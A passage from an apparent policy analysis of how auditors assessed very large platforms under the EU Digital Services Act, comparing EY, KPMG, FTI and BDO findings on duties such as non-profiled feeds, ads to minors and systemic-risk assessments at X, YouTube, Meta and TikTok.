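Vague wording can explain why auditors gave such thin reasons, but not why they gave positive verdicts with reasonable assurance, because auditors with doubts had other options. They could have disclaimed an opinion, as Zalando's auditor did for provisions it could not test. One was the provision on out-of-court dispute bodies, for which the Commission had not yet published a list. ISAE 3000 also lets an auditor report only on the aspects of a subject that have suitable criteria, and explain that the report covers nothing else. For Article 34, the auditor could have confirmed that the company had a documented process and disclaimed any opinion on whether the results were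 diligent. Readers would then have known what the auditor had checked, and a series of disclaimers citing vague wording would have given the Commission a strong reason to define the duty.

### A small model of a missed breach

Suppose a company really has breached a duty. The audit will report the breach only if testing reveals the facts, the standard allows those facts to count as a breach, and the auditor is willing to say so. If each chance assumes success at the step before, the overall chance is their product:

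P(breach reported) = P(testing reveals the facts) × P(standard counts them as a breach) × P(auditor says so)

The numbers below are invented. At the start, the chances are 0.3 for testing, 0.3 for the standard and 0.5 for the auditor's willingness to speak. Multiplying them gives the share of real breaches that the audit reports, which is 4.5%.

The last column shows how informative a clean report is. The calculation assumes that half of all companies comply and that auditors never report a breach where there is none. Out of 200 companies, the 100 that comply all get clean reports, and so do an average of 95.5 of the 100 in breach. The probability that a company with a clean report complies is therefore 100/195.5, or about 51%, compared with 50% before the audit.

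| | Testing | Standard | Auditor says so | Breach reported | Company with a clean report complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 51% |
| Clearer standard only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 54% |
| Better testing and bolder auditors only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.243 | 57% |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 79% |

A much clearer standard triples the number of breaches reported, but a clean report is still only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Using better auditors with the old standard doesn't achieve much more. Audits improve greatly when all three chances are high.

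In the model, the effect of a clearer standard depends on testing and willingness, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the failure was due to vague duties. A reform can look useless on its own and still be necessary. Raising the standard from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 9 percentage points to the chance of reporting a breach when testing and willingness are at their starting values, but almost 49 points when both are at 0.9.

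The three chances probably affect one another. With a definite standard, auditors know what to test for and have something to cite when a client objects, so it might raise all three, as someone who favours the vague-duties explanation could reasonably expect. But an auditor who wants to keep a client can accept a lenient benchmark, which lowers the chance that the facts count as a breach. Holznagel and EY disagree largely about who sets that benchmark. Holznagel thinks auditors help determine how demanding it is, while EY treats it as a matter for the company.

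The assumption of no false alarms also favors the audits. When a duty is vague, a strict auditor might report a breach where a court would find none, so negative conclusions would be less reliable too.

### Four tests

An audit report shows only the combined result of the testing, the standard applied and the auditor's willingness to say what it found. Separating these factors requires cases in which one changes and the others stay roughly the same. Four comparisons come fairly close to this.

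| Question | If vague duties were the main cause | If audit design was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Were precise duties audited better than open-ended ones? | Yes. The same auditors catch real breaches when the duty names a specific act. | Not by much. Auditors rely on documents and miss clear breaches too. |
| Did the choice of auditor change the result? | Firms differ haphazardly, mainly on open-ended duties. | Differences follow the firm's methods and incentives, even under the same wording. |
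| Could the Commission enforce the duties that auditors left unjudged? | Only with great difficulty, or after defining them first. | Yes, from the existing text. |
| Did audits improve once the duties were spelled out? | Yes, for the duties in question. | Very little, while companies still choose and pay their auditors. |

A positive conclusion on a precise duty may come from a good audit or a compliant company, so the comparison needs breaches known from another source, such as a Commission decision or researchers' own experiments. Even then, if auditors do better on precise duties, part of the reason may be that these duties tend to be cheaper to test and less embarrassing to fail. A company can repair an incomplete advertising library in a few weeks, whereas a finding that its feed harms children could lead to a large fine. Poor audits of precise duties would be stronger evidence, because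 vague wording cannot explain a missed breach of a clear rule. The rule does have to be clear, though, and even Article 38 is not clear in every respect.

Disagreement between auditors doesn't show which explanation is right, because vague wording and differences in skill and independence should both produce it. A reasoned negative conclusion on Article 34 from even one auditor would show that the text allowed such a conclusion, though not that it was correct. Conclusions may also differ because the companies do, and Holznagel notes that X may simply comply less than others. It is better to compare two auditors' reports on the same company, and Albert reports that X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first and second rounds. But the service and the list of duties under investigation can both change in a year. Methods can vary even within one firm. According to Chapman, EY compared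 YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the user's options, while its check of the same duty at Facebook seems to have been desk-based.

Unlike an auditor, the Commission can spend years on a case, and its reading of the Act carries legal weight, subject to the courts. EY gathered its evidence on YouTube in about seven months, from 20 February to 27 September 2024, while also checking dozens of other provisions. If the Commission establishes a breach of Article 34 or 35, that would show the words are definite enough to support a verdict, but an accounting firm might not have reached that verdict in the time it had. A lack of decisions would also be ambiguous. Albert attributes the slow enforcement to both the complexity of the framework and the backlash the Commission can expect from some US technology companies and the Trump administration.

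Auditors and companies gain experience each year, so audits might improve without any new guidance. Before-and-after studies therefore need to compare the clarified duties with duties that the Commission left alone. KPMG (2026) reports that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Companies may have complied better, but more lenient auditors or easier benchmarks would produce the same figures. What auditors tested and how they justified their verdicts would be better evidence of whether audits have improved. Guidance that arrives near the end of an audit period, or replaces one undefined adjective with another, would not fairly test the vague-duties explanation. A small improvement would not refute it either. With the invented numbers above, an audit with a much clearer standard still misses more than 85% of breaches, because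 testing is still weak and auditors are still reluctant.

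## Were precise duties audited better than open-ended ones?

If vague wording was the main reason the audits revealed so little, auditors should have done much better where the Act names a specific act or prohibition. Solarova and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on this. They chose three sets of rules about algorithms that an auditor cannot verify from documents alone:

- **Articles 27(3) and 38:** users must be able to change how a platform recommends content to them, and to choose a feed that does not rely on profiling.
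- **Article 28(2):** platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.
- **Article 26(3):** platforms may not target ads through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data on health, sexual orientation or political opinions.

They then compared how EY checked these rules at YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and how KPMG checked them at TikTok. Two of the researchers read each report in full. They coded the relevant passages for the auditor's method, cited evidence, acknowledged limits and conclusion, and added codes as they read, such as one for how the auditor interpreted an undefined term. The researchers put the results in a grid of twelve cells, one for each set of rules at each platform, then looked for patterns across it. They settled disagreements by discussion.

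The grid is small, and KPMG wrote only one of the four reports, so anything unusual in that report could be due to the firm or to TikTok. The researchers also read only the public versions, so they know only what the auditors reported doing. The cell for ads to minors on TikTok is effectively empty, because the researchers cite KPMG's disclaimer on Article 28(1), the general duty to protect minors, rather than anything on the advertising ban.

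### Turning off personalised recommendations

EY tested whether YouTube's controls worked by comparing recommendations before and after changing the settings. It concluded that recommendations no longer relied on profiling once the user had turned it off. Google's published report adds that EY repeated the steps a user would take and read source code to confirm that users can delete their profiles entirely. The report does not state how many accounts or recommendations EY compared, and Solarova and colleagues object that EY never measured how much influence the controls have.

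At Facebook and Instagram, the same firm checked that the controls existed and were easy for users to reach. Its two reports are nearly identical on this point, although the services differ.

At TikTok, KPMG took on the harder task of testing whether the options had worked throughout the audit period. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, KPMG found that the options altered the recommendations. But it could not get enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its systems during the period. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits on its evidence. EY had dealt with the same problem at YouTube by inspecting code and documentation and concluding that the system had not changed significantly.

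Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which candid auditors reach negative conclusions and confident ones reach positive conclusions with little published evidence. Four reports are too few to establish that. Still, a reader comparing TikTok's result with Facebook's would probably conclude that Facebook's controls worked better, when KPMG had simply required more of TikTok's.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's comparison also covers X, whose auditor, FTI, cut back its planned tests for Article 38 because the experts it needed were unavailable. Vague wording cannot explain that cutback, since FTI had already planned the tests.

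### A setting that did not last

Holznagel gives a clearer example of a problem that an auditor overlooked. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but the choice did not last. NGOs had criticised this, yet EY did not mention it as a problem. EY did catch the missing opt-out on Facebook Dating, since an auditor can see by inspection that an option is absent. The auditor has to select an option, close the app and reopen it to discover that the choice does not last.

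The District Court of Amsterdam later ruled on the same feature in a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. In October 2025, it found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The platforms returned users to the profiled feed at the start of each session and when they moved between sections. The court reasoned that choosing the non-profiled feed takes deliberate action, so moving to another section cannot count as a decision to reverse that choice. It also ordered Meta to make the option directly and easily accessible in several places, including Instagram's home page on Android, although EY had found the controls on both services "directly and easily accessible".

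The ruling does not prove that EY was wrong in 2024. EY's audit period had ended more than a year before the ruling, and Meta may have changed its interface in the meantime. The court also decided the case in summary proceedings, an urgent procedure for provisional orders. An appeal court upheld the order in March 2026, but by then Meta had dropped all but its procedural objections, chiefly over whether the case was urgent. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

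Article 38 does not say whether a user's choice of feed must persist, but the Amsterdam court settled the question from the Act's text and purpose, without any Commission guidance on Article 27(3). Holznagel thinks EY missed the problem because it never worked out what a real choice between feeds would require, which would make the failure partly one of interpretation. Even so, an auditor unsure of the law could have reported that the setting kept reverting and left the Commission to decide whether that was a breach. EY reported neither the reverting nor any doubt about the law, so its testing looks like the larger problem.

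### Ads to minors

The phrase "reasonable certainty" determines which children the advertising ban protects. Meta defined it as the age a user states. Google defined it as holding data that suggests the user is a minor, and uses a model to infer age from activity. A 13-year-old who claims to be 25 is therefore an adult under Meta's definition, while YouTube might still recognise that the user is a child.

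Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors, which made the auditor's work easier. In its YouTube audit, EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the model sorts minors from adults. Solarova and colleagues point out that EY gave no method or accuracy figure for this claim.

But they leave out EY's best evidence. EY inspected queries of YouTube's advertising logs that covered every ad request over a set period for users whose declared or inferred age was under 18. It used the results to verify that these users received no ads based on profiling. This is a good substantive test, though only for the children YouTube had recognised as under 18.

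The test cannot detect children whom the model mistook for adults, because their accounts never enter the query. EY could have estimated their number, for instance by running the model on accounts whose owners had proved their age. But the Act does not specify how many mistakes are compatible with "reasonable certainty", so EY could not have judged from that estimate whether the platform met the standard. A further complication is that, under Article 28(3), platforms need not process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

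### Ads based on sensitive data

The ban on using sensitive data is more definite, since it borrows its list of categories from EU data protection law. Even so, auditors checked three different safeguards:

- At YouTube, EY examined the list of data categories that Google allows for targeting, and obtained confirmation that Google's lawyers had reviewed it.
- At Facebook and Instagram, EY noted that the party controlling the data in an advertiser's campaign was responsible for it by contract.
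- At TikTok, KPMG tested whether the moderation system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords.

Meta's contract is the weakest evidence of the three, because it assigns blame for any breach but doesn't show whether one has occurred. KPMG did run a test, but an advertiser can target people with diabetes without using the word in an ad. Solarova and colleagues make the same criticism of YouTube's list, arguing that a combination of permitted categories may reach much the same audience as a forbidden one.

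None of the three checks covered who received the ads. Lawyers might disagree about whether targeting through such proxies breaks the ban, but auditors would first have had to find out whether it happens.

### Labels for influencers' ads

Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare a post commercial and to make that declaration clear to other users. Of the eight platforms that passed in DSA Observatory's comparison, four received comments. Every auditor asked managers how the process worked. Seven platforms had a tool for declaring commercial posts, and their auditors all opened it, but only five checked whether other users could see the label. EY was unusually thorough at YouTube, where it uploaded a test video, declared it commercial and confirmed that YouTube's database had recorded the declaration.

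The checks at other platforms were less thorough. At LinkedIn, Deloitte sampled a single video. At Pinterest, EY described the labels on paid ads but did not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest promotes to influencers. EY may therefore have examined the wrong tool, which a clearer law would not have prevented.

X had no labelling tool and expected users to type hashtags such as #ad. FTI recommended a proper tag but gave X a "positive with comments" conclusion, which X then cited as a reason not to add one. The unresolved question was whether a hashtag is a "functionality" that the platform provides, and more testing could not have answered it because nobody disputed how X worked. A similar question arose with YouTube, because creators could not declare ordinary videos commercial in its mobile app and Article 26(2) does not specify whether every app needs the tool. None of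 the eight reports proposed a threshold for when a platform has done enough.

### Duties that leave a record

Article 34(3), the record-keeping duty, is among the easiest to audit. It concerns documents, so a procedural check is enough. For YouTube, EY read Google's procedure, checked the storage location's retention policy and looked through the folders. EY still could not observe the full three-year retention period, because Google had submitted its first assessment only in August 2023. Almost all the conclusions on this duty were positive, but this reveals little because an undemanding auditor would probably have reached the same result.

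EY's work on Article 24(5) is better evidence of what the firm could do. Platforms must send a statement of reasons to a Commission database "without undue delay" when they remove or restrict content. Google's time limit was 72 to 96 hours. EY analysed the records for the whole audit period, found that YouTube had sent about 14% of these statements late, and gave a negative conclusion. The duty is vague as written, but Google's limit made it measurable. As the vague-duties explanation predicts, EY then tested it thoroughly and reported a result its client would not have liked. But Google had chosen the limit, and EY did not discuss whether four days was fast enough.

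The advertising repository is a counterexample, because the rule was clear but the auditor lacked evidence. Under Article 39, YouTube must keep each ad in a public database while the ad runs and for a year afterwards. Until 1 February 2024, more than halfway through the audit period, Google's database omitted certain deleted ads. EY could not obtain evidence of how many were missing, although Google had a legal duty to give auditors all relevant data. EY wrote that the effect was "potentially" material, but still labelled its conclusion "positive with comments".

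### Tests that auditors could have used

Solarova and colleagues recommend algorithmic auditing, in which researchers study a system from outside by feeding it controlled behaviour, often through automated accounts that pose as users ("sock puppets"), and recording its responses. This method can expose errors that do not appear in a company's documents. In earlier research that they cite, TikTok used "You commented on similar videos" to explain 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok explains its recommendations would have missed this error.

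To test the ban on profiled ads to minors, they propose comparing two groups of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Each account is assigned an interest, such as gaming or fitness, and builds up a history of related videos. The accounts then use the platform for up to an hour a day, for example over 20 days, while the researchers count ads that match the interest. Unless minors see significantly fewer matching ads than adults, the researchers conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

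This design would produce better evidence than reading a policy, but its pass mark is wrong. Suppose that 10% of ads would match an account's interest without any profiling, and that the actual figures are 40% for adults and 25% for minors. The platform would pass because minors see fewer matching ads than adults, although it still profiles them. A platform that obeys the law could also fail if the experiment used too few accounts to detect a real difference. A better test would give two groups of minors' accounts different histories and then show them the same videos. If their ads still differed according to their histories, that would be strong evidence of profiling.

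Variations on this experiment would fill several of the gaps above:

| Duty | Test | What it could reveal that inspection could not |
|---|---|---|
| Feed without profiling | Turn profiling off, reopen the app, and compare accounts with opposite histories | Whether the choice lasts and whether history still affects the feed |
| Ads to minors | Add accounts that claim to be 20 but behave like 14-year-olds | How often the platform fails to recognise a child |
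| Ads based on sensitive data | Compare accounts with and without a history of videos about an illness | Whether ads follow the illness without naming it |

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that sock puppets take a lot of programming, behave less naturally than real people and often produce results that are hard to replicate. Auditors could compensate for some of these weaknesses because, unlike outside researchers, they can compare the results with the platform's logs.

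In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) propose auditing illegal or harmful content by drawing samples of posts and having trained reviewers classify them. A sample taken before moderation shows which violations people upload, while one taken afterwards shows what users still see. The auditor can sample each language or type of content separately, so that an EU average does not hide problems in a small country. At least two people classify each post using a written guide, the auditor measures how often they agree, and a team of experts settles disagreements.

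Some platforms already do part of this. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Snapchat takes daily random samples to estimate how much content breaks its rules, and that YouTube has people review random samples to estimate how many violations its systems miss. Auditors could have repeated those estimates independently.

Auditors used small samples, mostly to check records. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and added at least 15 if it found an exception. If exactly 5% of items are wrong, the most EY allowed, the chance that a random sample of 25 contains no error is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. EY would need 59 items to bring that chance below 5%. It also tested controls, so it did not always depend on the sample alone. But 25 posts would be far too few for a content audit. If one post in a thousand is illegal, an auditor needs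 about 3,000 posts for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Holznagel suggests another test, which is to send a platform many notices about illegal content and observe how it handles them. Such testing took place under Germany's earlier law on social networks, so DSA auditors had a precedent.

### Missing definitions and missing tests

The first-round cases divide as follows:

| Duty and service | Was testing or evidence missing? | Was a definition missing? |
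|---|---|---|
| Reasons sent to the Commission's database, YouTube | No | Yes, but Google supplied a time limit |
| Advertising repository, YouTube | Yes, on the number of missing ads | No |
| Feed without profiling, Facebook and Instagram | Yes, on whether the choice lasts | Partly |
| Feed without profiling, X | Yes, FTI lacked experts | Partly |
| Ads based on sensitive data, all four services | Yes, on who receives the ads | Partly, on proxies |
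| Ads to minors, YouTube | Yes, on the model's accuracy | Yes, on how accurate it must be |
| Ads to minors, Facebook and Instagram | Yes, on children who misstate their age | Yes, on "reasonable certainty" |
| Influencer labels, Pinterest | Yes, on the tool for influencers | Partly |
| Influencer labels, X | No | Yes, on whether hashtags are enough |

YouTube's audit offers the cleanest comparison between precise and open-ended duties because one firm examined both at the same company. For the more precise duties, EY compared recommendations, inspected advertising logs and uploaded a test video, but for Article 34 it relied mainly on documents and managers' explanations. This difference supports the explanation that the audits revealed little because the duties were vague. KPMG reports that auditors used a substantive or mixed approach for most duties in the first round, although accountants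 use "substantive" loosely.

However, whether a breach would leave a record explains the results better than precision does. "Without undue delay" is vague, but submissions have timestamps, and EY found late ones. The ban on using sensitive data is fairly precise, but a breach might be visible only in the pattern of who sees which ads, and no auditor reported looking for one. Accounting firms are used to examining records, so their methods can explain this difference at least as well as the wording of the Act.

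Auditors sometimes tested open-ended duties too. For Article 28(1), the vague duty to protect minors, EY created a test account for a self-declared minor and checked that YouTube blocked mature content and showed suitable ads. EY could have kept such accounts running for several weeks, recorded what YouTube recommended to them, and reported the results under Article 34, even without a threshold for how much harmful content is too much.

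## Did the choice of auditor change the result?

X is the only platform whose auditor found failures in its main duties on systemic risk, and it replaced that auditor before the second round. Readers can therefore use X's audit reports to compare two firms' verdicts on one company under the same wording.

### What FTI found at X

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) covers X for the year to 23 August 2024. The firm followed standards from ISACA, an association for auditors of information systems, instead of ISAE 3000, and its team included former regulators and a machine-learning specialist. Albert recounts that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its handling of systemic risk. FTI began its audit three months later and still reached conclusions on X's systemic-risk duties.

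FTI gave a negative conclusion on Article 34(2) because X's risk assessment mentioned factors such as recommender systems and advertising but did not explicitly connect them to each risk. X told FTI that it had assessed its data practices in a separate document, which FTI never saw. FTI also could not tell whether X had considered deliberate manipulation when it assessed each risk.

FTI examined how X had scored one risk, the sale of illegal products and services. X listed five ways harm could occur and five safeguards, then halved the risk score without linking any safeguard to a particular harm or estimating how much it would help. FTI found that X had lowered scores in many of its assessments without supporting reasoning.

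FTI Consulting also criticized how X assessed "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", its policy of leaving some borderline posts online while limiting how widely they spread. X treated the policy only as a safeguard, but FTI wanted X to assess it as a possible source of risk too, since the posts stay up.

On Article 35(1), the duty to mitigate risks, FTI asked how X knew its measures worked. X's only indicator was how much violating content users reported after X's systems had missed it. FTI raised the need for better metrics several times, but X's staff did not seem to understand the point or consider it relevant. FTI could not interview some of the experts it needed, and the evidence it received was limited and partly redacted. It found that X did not know whether its safeguards were effective, and gave a second negative conclusion.

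FTI was milder on the other two risk assessment duties. It gave no conclusion on Article 34(3), the record-keeping duty, because X did not supply the supporting documents despite several requests. On Article 34(1), the general duty to assess systemic risks, its conclusion was "positive with comments". It found that X had identified, analysed and assessed its risks as required, and complained only that X had finished its first assessment after the deadline. That is difficult to reconcile with its view, under Article 34(2), that X's process was "not appropriately assessing risks".

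### X's refusal

X agreed to many of FTI's recommendations in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). For example, it promised to publish the grounds for users' complaints and to break down the accuracy of its content moderation by language.

X refused to act on the recommendations under Articles 34(2) and 35(1). It argued that the Commission was investigating the same duties, that their scope was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. On the missing documents, X replied that it kept all its risk assessments in a dedicated folder, but FTI had asked for the material behind those assessments.

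X also rejected FTI's call for stronger age checks under Article 28(1), the general duty to protect minors. FTI had given a negative conclusion because X accepted the age users entered unless it had contrary evidence. X replied that the article was "broadly drafted", that minors made up a very small share of its users, and that it would wait for the Commission's guidelines. It added that the technical standard FTI had suggested would involve collecting more personal data, which platforms cannot be required to do under Article 28(3).

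Vague wording clearly helped X. FTI had no authority to settle what the law required, so X could treat FTI's reading as one opinion among several. X's worry about conflicting instructions was also reasonable for some recommendations, since if it redesigned its risk assessment to suit FTI, it might have to redesign it again for the Commission. But measuring whether safeguards work is very unlikely to be a mistake, whatever the Commission decides. Albert calls X's argument a weak excuse for disregarding the findings altogether.

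### BDO's audit a year later

X then hired BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, starting the day after FTI's audit period ended. BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions, including Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1), because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. It gave none of the other 65 a negative conclusion.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
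|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1), transparency reports | Negative | Positive |
| Article 26(2), labels for commercial posts | Positive with comments | Positive |
| Article 27(2), explaining recommender systems | Negative | Positive |
| Article 28(1), protecting minors | Negative | Positive |
| Article 34(1), assessing systemic risks | Positive with comments | None |
| Article 34(2), factors that influence the risks | Negative | None |
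| Article 34(3), keeping supporting documents | None | Positive |
| Article 35(1), mitigating the risks | Negative | None |

X had rewritten its explanation of recommender systems and promised changes to its transparency reports, so BDO may have been right to pass X on both counts. But BDO also reported that X had made no changes to the audited systems during the period, and two of the better verdicts are hard to explain by improvements at X.

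The clearest case is the labelling of commercial posts. FTI had recommended that X add a tag for these posts, but X declined. BDO found that users were still relying on hashtags, yet it gave a plain "positive", a better verdict than FTI's on the same product under the same law.

The verdict on minors changed more. BDO checked that X did not activate accounts for users under 13 and that it restricted unsuitable ads for users under 18. Its published procedures include no check on children who lie about their age, which had been FTI's main concern. BDO also cited X's 2023 risk assessment, which FTI had criticised, as evidence that the company had considered the risks to minors. BDO gave no conclusion on whether X's risk assessments complied with the law.

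BDO's positive conclusion on record-keeping is also odd. BDO wrote that X had preserved its risk assessment for at least three years. But X completed its first one in September 2023, less than two years before the audit period ended, so BDO can at most have confirmed that X planned to keep it that long.

For 14 provisions, BDO examined only the design of X's processes because X reported no relevant events. One was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform of X's size had no such case in ten months, and FTI's report for the previous year refers to suspensions over illegal content.

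BDO gave a "negative" overall opinion without reaching any negative conclusions, which the Delegated Regulation's rule does not provide for. A reader who looked only at the overall opinions would therefore see no difference between the two audits. BDO explained that its opinion would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten provisions under investigation. X (2025) repeated this remark in its reply to BDO and had no recommendations to carry out.

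### Why auditors stay silent during investigations

BDO was following the position of the European Contact Group, an association of audit firms whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. According to Albert, the group advises auditors in its position paper that they should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. This approach led to the four disclaimers on the risk duties in the first round.

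The association reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. EY made the same argument in its Facebook audit, writing that the investigations might present "potentially significant contrary evidence" (quoted in Holznagel). BDO added that it did not know the criteria behind the proceedings against X, so it could not design suitable tests or identify every way X might have broken the law.

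This is a serious argument. An auditor who promises a high level of assurance should not ignore signs that a regulator has found something wrong, and a clean verdict shortly before a fine would mislead the public. Scott points out that something similar happened to FTI, which passed X on giving researchers access to public data even though the Commission had preliminarily found otherwise. The Commission's fine of December 2025 covered X's failure to give that access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

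BDO states in its report that it accepts no responsibility to anyone other than X, so it clearly considered the liability risk that Albert thinks explains the silence. But nearly all audit firms limit their liability this way, which makes the clause weak evidence of why BDO stayed silent.

Holznagel argues that the Act gives auditors no ground for skipping these duties, and rejects two possible defences besides confidentiality. An auditor might have an excuse if the company withheld evidence because of the investigation, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Companies also have only limited protection against incriminating themselves, and the auditors did not rely on it.

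Article 37(5) lets auditors explain why they were unable to audit something, but the Commission's investigation did not stop them from reading documents, questioning staff or testing the service. FTI did some of this at X while a similar investigation was under way. Holznagel also thinks that the opening of proceedings should give an auditor the "reasonable doubts" that make tests mandatory.

The association's argument is also a poor reason to withhold a negative conclusion. Unseen evidence that a company broke the law is a good reason to withhold a positive conclusion, but if an auditor's own work already shows a breach, more incriminating evidence will not reverse that result. The Commission might still interpret the law differently, but auditors face that risk with every open-ended duty, whether or not there is an investigation.

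An auditor can also describe what it found without giving a verdict. KPMG seems to have done this to a small extent with AliExpress, when it added a recommendation on new features to its disclaimer.

Vague wording cannot explain all the disclaimers, because some concerned duties that auditors can measure. EY gave no conclusion for Facebook on Article 24(5), the duty to send content decisions to the Commission's database, although it measured late submissions under the same duty at YouTube. KPMG, which audited TikTok, and BDO, which audited X, also skipped provisions on the public database of ads, one of the more precise duties in the Act. The auditors had usable methods for these duties but did not reach a verdict because of their industry's convention.

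Auditors may withhold a conclusion for a long time while the Commission investigates. BDO still had no conclusion on X's risk duties more than 18 months after the Commission opened its proceedings, and Albert warns that appeals could add years. KPMG reports that investigations continued to limit overall opinions in the second round of audits. This practice also removes audit scrutiny from the duties that the Commission most suspects platforms of breaching.

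### Choosing, paying and replacing the auditor

Albert suggests that X chose BDO because it could expect the firm to withhold its opinion. The order of events fits this account, but X's reasons are not public. The Act doesn't require a company to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules force companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence.

Of the 19 services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress switched auditors. If the switches had nothing to do with the auditors' conclusions, X had a 2 in 19 chance, or about 11%, of being one of the two. Coincidence is therefore fairly unlikely but far from impossible. AliExpress's first auditor had disclaimed an opinion on the risk duties, so criticism on systemic risk cannot explain that switch.

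The other 17 services kept their auditors, even though nearly all had received negative overall opinions. Companies evidently tolerate negative opinions over late notices or gaps in an advertising library. It is less clear whether they would tolerate a negative conclusion on systemic risk, because X is the only company that has received one, and it changed auditors.

Losing X potentially cost FTI nine more years of fees, since the Act lets a firm audit the same platform for up to ten years. FTI has also audited Pornhub, so it had other work of this kind, but other firms can still see that it lost X after criticising it. BDO's contract with X appears in its published report only as a page marked confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much money was at stake or how much testing the fee could have paid for.

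The independence rules also allow a firm to sell other services, such as tax advice, to a platform it audits, provided they are unrelated to the matters under audit. Scott notes that many of the large accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms they audited.

The auditors' declarations reveal little about this. FTI Consulting declared that the specialists it assigned had not worked on any X matter for at least 12 months, which leaves open whether their colleagues had. BDO declared that it had provided no prohibited services to X. Both statements address what the rules forbid, but an auditor could comply and still have a lot of permitted business to lose.

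### Did X simply comply less?

X may have received worse conclusions because of its own shortcomings. Holznagel raises this possibility, and FTI's report supports it. X missed a deadline, failed to produce documents and had almost no way of measuring its safeguards. Google could at least show EY a manual and written reasons for its scores.

But the two companies also had similar gaps, which their auditors treated differently. Under Article 34(2), both auditors wanted a clearer account of how factors such as recommender systems affected each risk, but EY gave YouTube a "positive with comments" conclusion and FTI gave X a negative one. X's gaps were probably larger, but neither auditor explained how large a gap had to be to warrant a negative conclusion.

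The contrast is sharper under Article 35(1), because neither company had shown that its measures worked. EY set effectiveness aside and passed YouTube, while FTI treated X's lack of proof as a failure to comply. The Act does not specify who must prove that a measure works, so each firm had to decide how to treat missing evidence. Even if Google deserved a better verdict than X, the difference between "positive" and "negative" depended heavily on that decision.

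### Was FTI a better auditor?

FTI's report disproves the claim that nobody could reach a negative conclusion on systemic risk without further guidance. FTI reached one from the same legal text, in about five months, with a client that withheld documents. But its report is a poor model for other auditors, and some of its weaknesses support the explanation that the audits revealed little because the duties were vague.

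FTI never said what a "robust" risk assessment would contain, so X had no stated standard on systemic risk to meet or dispute. Where its report was supposed to give audit criteria, FTI listed the kinds of information it had collected, such as interviews and internal documents. Holznagel credits FTI with revealing some of its standards indirectly, for example by using readability tests on X's terms and conditions.

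FTI's reading of Article 35 is also open to challenge. FTI assessed X against each measure the article lists and found X non-compliant on age verification. But the listed measures are optional, so the absence of one does not by itself prove a breach. FTI would have had to show that X needed age checks to respond reasonably and effectively to a particular risk.

Albert describes the failures FTI found as procedural, and warns that even a critical audit can encourage companies to improve their paperwork instead of their services. This is mostly fair, since FTI did not measure what X's algorithms recommended or produce its own estimate of any risk. FTI came closest to a substantive test when it challenged the halved score, because it questioned whether X's evidence justified the number. But a company could satisfy even that criticism with a better explanation, without changing its service.

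FTI Consulting was sometimes lenient about clearer duties. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. X didn't offer one for the system that ranks replies to posts until 9 August 2024, two weeks before the audit period ended. FTI rated X "positive with comments" on this duty, even though it had not tested the new option. EY had counted a similar gap on Facebook Dating as a failure even after Meta fixed it.

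FTI also could not get X's advertising database to work through the programming interface that the Act requires, which lets outside software retrieve the data. FTI admitted that it had no reasonable assurance on this point but still passed X on the provision. The Commission's later fine also covered the database. Neither vague wording nor a simple contrast between a strict FTI and lenient accounting firms explains these verdicts.

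Wikipedia's result is another reason not to assume that smaller or more specialised firms are stricter. Its auditor, Holistic AI, was the only other one from outside the large accounting firms, and it gave the most favorable overall opinion. That opinion may also reflect better compliance or fewer applicable duties, since Wikipedia is a non-profit encyclopedia without advertising.

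## Could the Commission enforce the duties that auditors left unjudged?

The Commission has found two online marketplaces in breach of the duty to assess systemic risks. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, and in July it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing both to assess its risks and to reduce them. KPMG, AliExpress's first auditor, had given no conclusion on either duty because the Commission was investigating. In announcing the fines, the Commission cited no guidelines on illegal goods and relied on the text of the Act, which the auditors also had.

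### Temu's risk assessment

Temu was not among the 19 services in the first audit round, because the strictest duties did not apply to it until 2024. It carried out its first risk assessment that October, according to Retail Systems' *European Commission finds Temu in breach of DSA over illegal products*. The Commission opened proceedings on 31 October 2024, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and imposed the fine on 28 May 2026.

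According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It had also not properly considered how its recommender systems, and the influencers who promote its products, could spread illegal products further.

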